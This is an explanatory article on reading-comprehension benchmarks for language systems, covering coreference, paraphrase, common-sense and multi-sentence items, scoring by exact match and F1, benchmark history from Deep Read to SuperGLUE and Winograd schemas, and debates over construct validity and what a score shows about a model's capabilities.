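# Reading-comprehension benchmarks and the capabilities they test: coreference, paraphrase, common sense and multi-sentence inference

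## Passages, questions and the four abilities

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of texts and questions, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare computer systems. The idea comes from school, where teachers judge how much pupils understood a story by their answers to questions about it. Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, have given machines such tests since the late 1990s. People often take a high score to mean that a system understands what it reads.

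Whether a score can bear that meaning depends on what a system has to do to get the answers right. Test designers have tried to call on four abilities in particular: working out what words refer to, recognising the same meaning in different words, supplying everyday knowledge that the text leaves out, and putting several sentences together. A made-up passage of three sentences has room for all of them:

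> Maria lent her umbrella to Tom before the storm. When he came back that evening, his coat was dripping but his hair was dry. She thanked him for returning it and hung it by the stove.

One scored question, together with its passage and any answer options, is an item. Here are four items on this passage, with their answers:

1. Who came back that evening? (Tom)
2. What did Tom borrow? (an umbrella)
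3. Why was Tom's hair dry? (the umbrella kept the rain off it)
4. What did Maria hang by the stove? (the umbrella)

### The four abilities

"Who came back?" tests coreference, which means that two or more expressions in a text refer to the same thing. The second sentence of the passage has only "he", so the reader has to link that pronoun to its antecedent (the earlier expression it refers to), "Tom".

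This item also has a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the ability the item is meant to test. Only one name in the passage fits "he", so a system that knows Tom is usually a man's name and Maria a woman's can answer correctly without working out who went out in the storm. If Maria were changed to Mark, and "her umbrella" to "his umbrella", the shortcut would no longer work. The reader would have to notice that the person with the borrowed umbrella is the one likely to come home with a wet coat and dry hair. Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019), in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, describe the same weakness in questions that begin "What year". If the passage contains only one year, a system can ignore the rest of the question.

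Answering "What did Tom borrow?" depends on recognizing paraphrase, different wording that expresses the same meaning. The passage describes the event from the giver's side with "lent", and the question describes it from the receiver's side with "borrow", so a system that searches the passage for "borrow" will find no match.

Explaining the dry hair takes common sense, the everyday knowledge that a writer leaves unstated because readers already have it. The passage never mentions rain, that Tom opened the umbrella, or that an umbrella protects a head better than it protects a coat. Common sense differs from knowledge of particular facts, though the line between them is hard to draw. Gardner's team give the example of a passage about a presidential visit and a question about the population of the country visited. Answering takes some understanding of the passage but also a figure that the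 passage does not contain, and they would keep such questions out of a reading test.

The stove question needs multi-sentence inference because no single sentence of the text gives the answer. The last sentence has only "it", and the word "umbrella" appears two sentences earlier. The dripping coat mentioned in between is a tempting wrong answer, since a wet coat is something people might hang by a stove. The word "returning" rules out the coat, because Tom can only return what he was lent, and the first sentence identifies that as the umbrella.

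This last item also needs coreference, for "she" and "it", and the link between lending and returning. If a system answers "his coat", any of these steps may have failed, and the answer alone does not show which. Such overlap is normal. Gardner and colleagues hold that the boundaries between these kinds of question are fuzzy and that no dataset can test one kind alone.

### Answer formats

A designer must also choose an answer format. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) identifies four, and each one changes what the umbrella passage can test.

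In span extraction, the system picks out a continuous stretch of the passage, such as "umbrella" or "her umbrella". This works well for the question about borrowing but badly for the one about the dry hair, because no stretch of the passage states the reason. A benchmark that accepts only spans therefore tends to favour questions whose answers are stated in the text.

In multiple choice, the system selects from a list, such as "the umbrella", "the coat", "the stove" and "a hat". The wrong options, called distractors, are meant to mislead a system that is guessing. In a fill-in-the-blank, or cloze, item, the system supplies a missing word: "Maria hung the ____ by the stove." In the free-answer format, it can write any answer. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* that these formats can overlap, since some tests give the system a blank and a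 list of candidates to fill it with.

Liu and colleagues judge cloze items to be the easiest format to produce and score, but a single word or name tests little. Free answers come closest to how people use reading-comprehension systems, but they are the hardest to mark automatically. Gardner's team attribute most shortcuts to a small set of possible answers. They argue that even span extraction is in effect multiple choice with about a hundred options, and far fewer once a system can tell which phrases look like answers.

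### Exact match, F1 and chance level

Multiple-choice questions are scored by accuracy, the share a system gets right. Span answers need a more forgiving score, because people disagree about where an answer begins and ends. The two usual scores come from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Exact match is 1 if the system's answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 measures how many words the two answers share. Both scores ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the".

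Suppose the reference answer to the question about borrowing is "umbrella" and the system answers "her umbrella". Exact match is 0, since "her" is not one of the ignored words. For F1, first take precision, the share of the system's words that are in the reference: one of two, or 1/2. Then take recall, the share of the reference's words that the system produced: one of one, or 1. F1 combines them:

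F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

Had the system answered "the umbrella", both scores would be 1.

F1 can also give credit for a wrong answer. If the question is "What was dry?", the reference is "his hair" and the system answers "his coat", precision, recall and F1 are all 1/2, although the answer is false. To reduce the effect of wording, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three human answers to each test question and used the system's highest F1 against any of them. When they held out one person's answer and scored it against the others, people reached 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the shortfall came from including or omitting nonessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

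A score should also be compared with what a program could get without understanding the passage. One baseline is the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% on a yes-or-no question. When the answer is a span of text, chance is close to zero; random guesses on the SQuAD test set scored 1.3% on exact match and 4.3% on F1. Always giving the most common answer often scores higher than chance. If 65% of the correct answers in a yes-or-no test are "no", a program that always answers "no" scores 65% without reading the passage. An accuracy of 66% on that test is then almost no evidence of comprehension, even though it is well above the chance level of 50%.

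### From school stories to language models

Programs that answered questions about stories existed in the 1970s, but the modern line of benchmarks starts with school worksheets. For *Deep Read* (1999), Hirschman, Light and colleagues bought remedial reading material for American pupils in grades 3 to 6. It contained about 60 stories for development and 60 for testing, each with who, what, when, where and why questions. Their system treated every sentence as an unordered bag of words and chose the one that shared the most words with the question. With some extra processing, it found the right sentence 30 to 40% of the time, against a chance level of 4 to 5%. It did worst on "why" questions, finding the right sentence around 20% of the time.

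In the umbrella passage, word matching picks the right sentence for "What did Tom borrow?" because only the first sentence contains the word "Tom". It does not have to connect lending with borrowing. For pronouns, Hirschman and colleagues used a simple rule that replaced "he" or "she" with the nearest person named earlier. In this passage, the rule gets "he" right but turns "She thanked him" into "Tom thanked Tom".

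*MCTest* (Richardson, Burges and Renshaw, 2013) made the reading test larger and harder to pass by matching words. Its main set has 500 short stories that a seven-year-old could follow, each with four questions and four options per question. People hired through an online marketplace for small jobs wrote the stories and questions. Because the stories are fiction, a system cannot look the answers up elsewhere. The writers had to mark at least two of their four questions as needing more than one sentence, and software checked that the correct option was not the only one to appear in the story. In one story, a turtle named James orders 15 bags of fries, and the question is what he did next. The correct option is "went home without paying", while the story's wording is that he "didn't pay, and instead headed home", so the question tests both paraphrase and keeping track of events.

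Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, were becoming popular, but two thousand questions were too few to train them. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) generated questions without having people write them. The CNN and Daily Mail news sites published bullet-point summaries with their articles. The team blanked out one name at a time in these summaries and obtained more than a million cloze questions. They worried that a system might answer from general knowledge, since anyone can complete "Could Saccharin help beat X?" without the article. So they replaced every name with an arbitrary marker and reshuffled the markers each time a system saw the item.

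Always choosing the article's most frequent marker scored 33.2% on the CNN questions, and the best neural model scored 63.8%. The team believed that after this treatment a score "truly measures reading comprehension capability". A year later, in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) reached 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on the Daily Mail with fairly simple systems, and judged that this was close to the best anyone could do. Scores could not go much higher because the automatic processing had left many questions that nobody could answer. In one, the software gave the same woman two markers because it had failed to link "Kate Middleton" with "The Duchess of Cambridge".

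SQuAD returned to human-written questions, on a larger scale. Paid workers wrote 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted the answer to each in the text. Rajpurkar's team encouraged them to use their own words and disabled copying on the web page. The team then sorted a sample of 192 questions by what each required, placing some in more than one group. In 64.1%, the question and the answer sentence differed in grammatical structure, while 33.3% required matching synonyms and 9.1% required world knowledge. Only 13.6% required information from several sentences, including the questions that required resolving a pronoun.

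If the sample is typical, a system could fail every SQuAD question that requires resolving a pronoun or using a second sentence, get all the others right, and still score about 86%, which is roughly the human F1. SQuAD mostly tested the ability to match a question to a differently worded sentence. Scores rose quickly, from 51.0% F1 for the first paper's model to 77.8% for a published model that *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) cited within months.

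*GLUE*, the General Language Understanding Evaluation (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), then combined nine existing tasks and averaged the results into one number. Every input is a sentence or a pair of sentences, not a passage in the ordinary sense, but several of the tasks test a single ability used in reading. Two test whether a system can recognize paraphrase, with pairs of sentences in one and pairs of questions in the other. Four test natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. "Maria lent her umbrella to Tom" entails "Tom borrowed an umbrella" and leaves open whether Tom owns one himself. One of the four inference tasks reuses Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to.

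GLUE also came with a diagnostic set of 1,100 hand-made inference examples, labelled for coreference, common sense, world knowledge and many finer points of grammar and logic. Its makers said that two models can be compared on the same label, but warned against comparing one model's results across labels. A model may do worse on the common-sense examples than on the coreference ones only because the common-sense examples are harder.

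GLUE's average score was 70.0 at launch. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported that it had reached 83.9 by May 2019, and measured human performance at 87.1. The human scores came from non-experts who had learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. By early July, the best system had scored 88.4.

The jump came from a change in training method. Developers first trained a network on huge amounts of ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. They then trained it further on the benchmark's own training questions, adjusting its internal numbers to suit that task, which is called fine-tuning. BERT, which Google released in 2018, was the best-known model of this type.

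In response, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) created *SuperGLUE*, which kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and added six that were manageable for people but not for BERT. The eight tasks are closer to reading comprehension than GLUE's nine, and several test abilities that the umbrella passage requires. One is a pronoun task made from Winograd schemas. Another has systems choose the more likely cause or effect of an everyday event. A third, MultiRC, has questions that need facts from several sentences. In one of its stories, Susan invites five friends to her birthday party. The first cannot come because she is sick, but later all five turn up. The question is whether the sick friend recovered. No sentence contains the answer, but the story as a whole makes it clear.

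The estimated human average on SuperGLUE was 89.8, and the best BERT-based system scored 71.5. The pronoun task shows why scores should also be compared with the result of always giving the most common answer. People got every item right, while BERT got 64.3%, slightly below the 65.1% from always giving the most common answer.

Since about 2020, general-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, have largely replaced systems trained for one test. With prompting, the user gives the model the passage, the question and perhaps a few worked examples, and the model answers with no further training. Unlike a fine-tuned model, a prompted one has not been trained on thousands of questions from the same writers, but its pretraining text may have included the test itself, a problem researchers call contamination. Passages have grown longer too. *MCTest* stories ran to 150 to 300 words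 and the CNN articles to about 760, whereas current models accept whole books, and newer benchmarks make use of that. A book-length test also requires finding the relevant page, which Gardner's team leave out of their definition of reading comprehension.

### Which benchmarks still separate systems

Current chatbots easily answer the four questions about Maria's umbrella, and the classic benchmarks have left models little room to improve for years. On the CNN and Daily Mail questions, systems were near the estimated ceiling by 2016. Models passed the human score on GLUE in 2019. Zeng and colleagues reported that the best models had also passed the human score on SQuAD 1.1, the dataset's standard release, by 2020, but still saw a "giant gap" between those models and human readers.

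A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them, which is not quite the same as systems passing the human score. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) count a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are both statistically indistinguishable and near the highest anyone has reached. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the expected error. On their index, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant.

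The count of 29 depends a good deal on one setting. Large test sets would make the expected error tiny, so Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 94% on a test of 10,000 items, their formula treats the test as if it had 100 items and gives an index of about 0.91 out of 1, which they class as very high saturation. With the full 10,000, the index is practically zero, because a one-point gap on so many items is unlikely to be luck. When they used the full counts on their own data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, but the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed.

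A benchmark is saturated when systems' scores cluster near perfect. If the benchmark is valid, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, the systems may have mastered that ability. But the benchmark may equally be too small or too coarse to detect the remaining differences between systems, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which is true.

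## What it takes to infer an ability from a score

Testing comprehension requires some idea of what comprehension is. Gardner and colleagues postulate that a person or machine understands a passage if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it. They consider this ability sufficient for understanding but not necessary, since there are surely other ways to show understanding. The word "arbitrary" makes the postulate hard to apply, because a system that correctly answers all four *MCTest* questions about a story might fail a fifth. Someone has to choose questions that can represent all the rest, and the postulate gives no criterion for choosing them.

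### Levels of comprehension

In psychologists' most influential model of human reading, which Walter Kintsch proposed in 1988, a reader builds three representations of a text. The surface structure consists of the text's words and grammar. The textbase consists of the separate statements in the text, called propositions, and the links between neighbouring ones. The situation model is a coherent picture of what the text describes. Readers build it from the text and their background knowledge, and use it to keep track of time, place, causes, intentions and objects.

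In the story about Maria's umbrella, the textbase includes the facts that Maria lent Tom an umbrella and that he came back with a wet coat. In the situation model, Tom walks through the rain with the umbrella over his head and his coat gets soaked below it, although none of this is in the text.

In *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021) applied these levels to machine tests. One of their examples is an *MCTest* story in which a princess, while her mother sleeps, climbs out of a tower window and wanders into a forest. "Who climbed out of the castle?" needs only the surface structure, because the answer is the subject of one sentence. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" needs the textbase, because the reader has to work out who "she" is and see that climbing out of the tower was an escape. A question about what would have happened if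 the mother had been awake needs a situation model, because the reader has to imagine a different course of events.

Sugawara's team put coreference, common-sense reasoning and multi-hop reasoning (answering in steps that each depend on the last) at the level of the textbase. All of these can be done one link at a time, so a system might do well on benchmarks for each without ever assembling the links into a whole. In 2021 the team judged that most existing datasets were poor at testing for a situation model. As remedies, they suggest asking the same question about several versions of a passage that describe slightly different situations, or using fiction or questions about situations that nobody has written about. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. A reader has to work that out from what crocodiles'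 legs are like and what a steeplechase involves.

The levels are more useful for planning a test than for interpreting an answer. Sugawara and colleagues admit that a reader might answer the question about where the princess wandered just by looking for a place in the passage. They assigned the question to the textbase level because of how they expect a person to answer it, but a machine may answer it differently.

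### Deciding what to ask

In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) propose that benchmark makers first list what a reader ought to know, and then write the questions. They complain that benchmark makers instead look for questions that seem hard, and compare this to training to be a sprinter by copying whatever looks strenuous at the gym. Question writers also tend to skip what people find obvious, although a system that misses it has not understood the story.

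A "template of understanding" for stories has four groups of questions: where the people and things are at each point, when each event happens and in what order, how one event physically causes another, and why the characters act as they do. The questions come from research on what human readers attend to. The answers are meant as a minimum, since the template leaves out such things as the story's message.

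In one example, a dog named Rover runs out of the door on a rainy day, barks when he feels the rain and goes straight back in. A good explanation of why he went back in compares what he did with what he might have done. He stays dry indoors and gets wet outdoors, and most dogs would rather not get rained on. The full set of answers also includes facts few people would think to ask about, for example that it is still raining at the end.

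Dunietz's team tried the template on two stories from RACE, a benchmark built from English exams for Chinese school pupils. They wrote 201 multiple-choice questions in 98 groups, with the questions in each group asking for the same information in different words. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had scored 81.75% on RACE after fine-tuning. On the new questions it scored 37%, compared with 15% for chance and 96% for two educated adults. When a group counted as correct only if every question in it was answered correctly, XLNet's score fell to 20%, compared with 4% for chance and 93% for the adults.

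XLNet's exam score was a poor guide to what else it could answer about stories from the same source. Its score fell from 82% to 37%, on questions that people found easy. Two stories and one old model are too little evidence to say anything about current systems.

### From right answers to an ability

The usual reasoning from a benchmark score to an ability goes like this:

1. This item requires ability S.
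2. The system answers the item correctly.
3. So the system has S.

The conclusion follows if "requires" means no other way to reach the answer exists. Designers often have evidence only that a person would use S. If a shortcut exists, the first statement is false and the argument fails, even if the system has S. Adding items does not repair the argument if the new items have the same weakness.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a system solves a share s of the items by using the ability. Of the remaining items, a share u is open to a shortcut that the system has picked up and that always leads to the right answer. On everything else, it guesses among k options. Its expected accuracy is then:

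accuracy = s + (1 − s) × [u + (1 − u)/k]

With four options, a system that uses the ability to solve 80% of the items and knows no shortcuts (s = 0.8, u = 0) scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. A system that lacks the ability but has a shortcut for 80% of the items (s = 0, u = 0.8) gets the same score, as does one that combines the two with s = 0.6 and u = 0.5.

The reason is easier to see in the formula for the expected share of wrong answers:

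1 − accuracy = (1 − s) × (1 − u) × (1 − 1/k)

Here s and u affect accuracy in exactly the same way, so accuracy alone cannot separate them. A larger test reduces the effect of luck but not this uncertainty. Even a perfect score shows only that each item could be answered using the ability or a shortcut.

In this model, the score sets an upper limit on s. If a system scores 85% on questions with four options, s can be at most 0.8. Researchers need separate evidence about u to narrow the estimate. If they found that half the items the system could not otherwise solve were open to a shortcut, s would be 0.6.

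Suppose XLNet used no shortcuts. With the chance level of 15% in place of 1/k, its score of 37% would mean that it solved about 26% of the questions by understanding the story. It should then have solved about the same share of the groups, because knowing where Mr. Green drove does not depend on how the question is worded. But its group score of 20%, with chance at 4%, gives only about 17%. The difference suggests that some of XLNet's right answers depended on cues in one particular wording, though 98 groups are too few to confirm this.

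### When wrong answers hide an ability

The upper limit also has a weakness, because it assumes that a system with the ability always gets the item right. If a system solves every item but the scoring program wrongly marks 15% of its answers as incorrect, that system too scores 85%.

A model can fail a test without lacking the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), mention a test on which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at programming after an update. The model had only changed how it laid out its code, and the scoring rule did not handle the new layout. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), one failed item does not prove that a capability is missing, because the output may be unstable, the wording ambiguous, or the answer read incorrectly. The paper defines capability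 as a stable pattern over groups of similar items.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a person or system knows, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why fluent speakers stumble over long sentences: they know the grammar but run out of working memory. Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that people who compare machines with humans have neglected this distinction, and he draws on studies of infants and animals to suggest better practice.

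When psychologists show babies an object that appears to float in mid-air, the babies stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect it to fall. Yet they drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, because their poor control of their hands hides what they know. In other cases the ability really is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English words, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that he lacked the capacity for language than a failure to speak would have been.

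Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison between people and machines fair: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. His examples come mostly from image recognition. Some systems label patterns of visual noise as, for example, a crossword puzzle, which is less absurd given that they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When researchers made people choose from such labels too, people's choices matched the machines' more often than chance would predict.

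The same checks apply to reading tests. XLNet had been trained on questions with four options, but the new questions often had more. Dunietz's team split those questions into several smaller ones and gave credit only if XLNet answered all of them correctly. They adjusted the chance level to match, but the format was still unfamiliar and demanding, which may account for part of the low score. Comparisons can also be unfair to people. Those tested on GLUE had far less practice than systems such as BERT, which may be why they scored lower on some tasks.

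The opposite risk is measuring machines against an inflated picture of human ability, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses as "anthropofabulation." Human readers also guess and skim, so a shortcut that counts against a machine must also count against the people who set the human score.

### What it means to have a capability

Saying that a model "can" resolve a pronoun could mean that it does so reliably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which is about training models to reason, counts a task as within a model's capability when the probability of success is above a set threshold. The threshold excludes lucky guesses. The paper also takes it to ensure that the model has the "intrinsic features" needed for the task, but that inference fails in the formula above, because a model that has memorized the answers also succeeds almost every time.

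Harding and Sharadin agree that a capability requires reliable success, but add two qualifications. A model may have a capability that it does not show under poor conditions, such as a badly worded prompt, and its success must not be a coincidence. They imagine a man named Kevin who correctly sorts Ming vases from forgeries. If he is separating worn vases from well-kept ones, and all the forgeries happen to be worn, he does not have the ability to detect forgeries.

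Their definition is roughly this: a model can do X if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to. Trying, in their sense, involves no will or intention. It means that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at doing X. They propose a test with two parts:

- The output changes when a tester changes something in the input that matters to X.
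- The output stays the same when the tester changes something that does not matter to X.

If a model answers 57 to 23 + 34 by adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, the same correct answer is no evidence of addition, because it no longer depends on the numbers.

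One question about the umbrella story is what Maria hung by the stove. Replacing "storm" with "downpour" should not change the answer. If the last sentence becomes "She took his coat from him and hung it by the stove", the answer should change from the umbrella to the coat. A system that always chose the first object in the story would give the same answer before and after this change.

Harding and Sharadin would evaluate a model by discarding outputs that do not count as attempts and measuring how often the rest succeed. A refusal would then not count as evidence of inability, and a right answer reached by a shortcut would earn no credit. In the example with s = 0 and u = 0.8, no outputs would be left to count. They warn against claiming much about a capability when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

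The approach explains well why the addition example and Kevin's vases feel like cheating. Its behavioural test has limits, which the two philosophers acknowledge. It cannot distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour in every condition, so researchers may have to look inside the model instead. For some abilities, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, which leaves almost no irrelevant changes to try. The tester must also already know which changes matter to the ability, and working that out is a large part of the problem for an ability as loosely defined as common sense.

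### Three accounts of construct validity

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. An unobservable trait or ability that a test is designed to measure is called a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that construct. The term goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). There are three main accounts of what the evidence should be.

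Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. Skill at coreference, for example, should go with high scores on other pronoun tests and with keeping track of the characters in a novel, and much less with skill at mental arithmetic. Researchers check whether scores are related where theory predicts a link (convergent evidence) and unrelated where it predicts none (discriminant evidence).

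Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, shifted attention from the test to what people conclude from its scores and do with them. A score is valid only under a particular interpretation, and someone has to argue for that interpretation with evidence for each step. Sugawara and colleagues follow Messick, who distinguishes six aspects of validity, including how well the items cover the ability being tested and the consequences of using the test. They consider the "substantive" aspect the most important, which concerns evidence that test-takers reach their answers by the intended steps. A designer could collect such evidence by adding questions about those steps. For example, before asking where a princess went after escaping, the test could ask who escaped and from where.

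*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a simpler and stricter causal condition. A test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this standard, a coreference benchmark does not measure coreference in a group of systems that all have s = 0, because their scores would differ only if some had learned more shortcuts than others.

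For language models, Freiesleben (2026) argues for the first account in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. He thinks the causal account is too strict. Nobody has shown that a model contains anything corresponding to "reasoning", and research on models' internals has mostly explained much narrower behaviour, such as addition. The account based on interpretation and use is, in his view, too lenient, because it offers little help in saying what the construct is. A network gives the construct a meaning without any claim about what exists inside the model.

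Freiesleben proposes that before building a benchmark, researchers write down how the capability relates to simpler tasks and to other capabilities. He suggests borrowing a well-supported theory of human abilities as a first draft. Researchers then build a benchmark for each task, combine the task scores, and check whether the results across many models fit the predicted pattern. Psychologists rarely take this last step, and as a result, Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben expects the step to be easier with language models, since giving the same model another hundred tests takes little effort. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

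If the pattern does not fit, either the benchmarks or the theory may be wrong, and the data alone are not enough to tell which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is less mature.

Borsboom and his co-authors, who take the causal view, give the strongest reply: "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Suppose that in two coreference benchmarks the right answer is usually the most recently mentioned name. Systems that have learned this pattern will do well on both, and their scores will correlate strongly even though none of them resolves pronouns. In an earlier paper, *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), the same three psychologists argue that a statistical model of differences between individuals does not by itself support causal conclusions about any one of them. A pattern across a hundred language models might therefore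 not show how any one of them reaches its answers.

Freiesleben replies that if a real cause exists, it should produce systematic correlations, so fitting the network is at least necessary for there to be such a cause. Even if there is none, a good fit gives people some justification for using words like "reasoning" to describe what models do.

The objection from Messick and Kane's side is that a network clarifies what a word means but does not show that a score is good enough for a decision. Dunietz and colleagues note that current tests may suffice for a chatbot that looks things up in product manuals, while a tool for assessing legal claims would need a much deeper grasp of events. The same score could support the first use but not the second. Freiesleben accepts that his account would need to borrow from Messick and Kane's when legal and ethical questions become prominent. Kane, in turn,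 thought that claims about abstract constructs usually need a network to support them.

The accounts conflict less in practice than in theory, because they suit different questions. A company choosing a model for a particular job needs only an argument that the score supports that use. But the claim that a system answers pronoun questions by working out what the pronouns refer to is a claim about causes. Correlations between benchmarks can be evidence against that claim, but they cannot establish it while the system might be using a shortcut that works on all of those benchmarks.

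### What benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of the field, helps show how much of this evidence benchmark makers provide. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out clearly irrelevant papers, leaving 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, how it did so, and what its makers concluded.

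| What the papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence or arguments for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others on similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

The first figure includes definitions that the reviewers classed as contested, which were 47.8% of those given, so only about 41% of the papers had a widely agreed definition. The bar for the second figure was also fairly low, since it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' needs better. As for the third, about two-thirds of the papers had no comparison with similar benchmarks, which is the obvious starting point for building a network of expected correlations.

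These numbers describe what authors wrote, and a benchmark can be valid even if its authors never argued that it was. The coding also involved a good deal of judgement. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only conference papers, so it excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

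In 61.2% of cases, the papers treated what they measured as a combination of several abilities. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring these abilities separately where possible, which bears directly on reading tests. Their example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems, whose makers attributed its difficulty to the combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A model that gets a problem wrong may have reasoned badly or misread the question, and the single score does not distinguish the two.

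## Questions built to require coreference

In the umbrella passage, a system could answer "Who came back that evening?" by matching "he" to the only man's name. A real test of coreference needs at least two antecedents that fit the pronoun's gender and number, and only the meaning of the text should decide between them. The best-known items of this kind are Winograd schemas. They take their name from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains this example:

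> The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they [feared/advocated] violence.

In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", readers take "they" to be the councilmen. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated", readers take "they" to be the demonstrators instead. Only the verb changes, so readers must be using knowledge of why a council might refuse a permit.

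### How twin sentences block shortcuts

Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 to test machines with such pairs. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), some of whom helped to develop the test, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They list six conditions for a valid schema:

1. The two sentences are identical except for a word or two.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
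3. The natural reading of the pronoun differs between the two.
4. Word meanings alone do not rule out a candidate. A sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant fails, since pills cannot be pregnant.
5. Words that often occur together do not give the answer away. If a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, the link between "racecar" and "fast" is enough.
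6. Both sentences sound natural, ideally so natural that a reader would not notice the ambiguity.

Levesque's own example became the standard one: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." A second version replaces "large" with "small". The test-taker sees one version, chosen at random, and has to say whether the trophy or the suitcase is too large (or too small).

When a test uses a random half of each pair, a program gains no advantage from cues that don't depend on the changed word. Suppose a program always picks the most recently mentioned noun. It answers "the suitcase" for both halves, which is right for "small" and wrong for "large", so its expected score is 50%, the same as for guessing. A program that always picks the subject of the sentence does no better. But a program can still exploit the changed word if that word is associated with one of the candidates,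 as "fast" is with "racecar". Conditions 4 and 5 are meant to exclude such cases.

Levesque and his collaborators expected schemas to be easy to write, but Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. Readers of English interpret pronouns by habits that common sense often fails to override. If a text says first that Barbara has two sons and then that Ann has no children, readers take "her children" in the next sentence to mean Ann's, and are puzzled. Other attempts failed because of word associations. Davis had to give up a schema in which Tom's books are full of mistakes and some of "them" are foolish in one version and worthless in the other, because "foolish mistake" is such a common phrase.

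The Winograd schema collection grew to only 150 schemas, and most researchers report results on a standard set of 273 sentences. The experts who wrote the schemas missed some cues, and another team found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be answered from simple associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs far more often than trees, so the word "repaired" is enough to suggest the roof.

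### From chance to 90%

The only Winograd Schema Challenge competition was held in 2016. Its qualifying round used 60 pronoun problems from existing texts, which are easier to collect than Winograd schemas but don't come in pairs where a small change in wording changes the answer. In a typical problem, from *Little Women*, Mrs. March gives a mother tea while "she" dresses the baby as if it were her own. The best of six systems got 58% right and most of the others did no better than chance, so the round with real schemas was never held.

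A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so a program can replace "it" with "the trophy", then with "the suitcase", and choose the more probable sentence. This method scored 63.7% on the test's 273 sentences in 2018. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and his collaborators reached 72.5% by fine-tuning BERT on other pronoun problems. By November the record was 90.1%. In two studies, people scored 92.1% and 96.5%. On 273 items, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the test could barely separate the best system from people.

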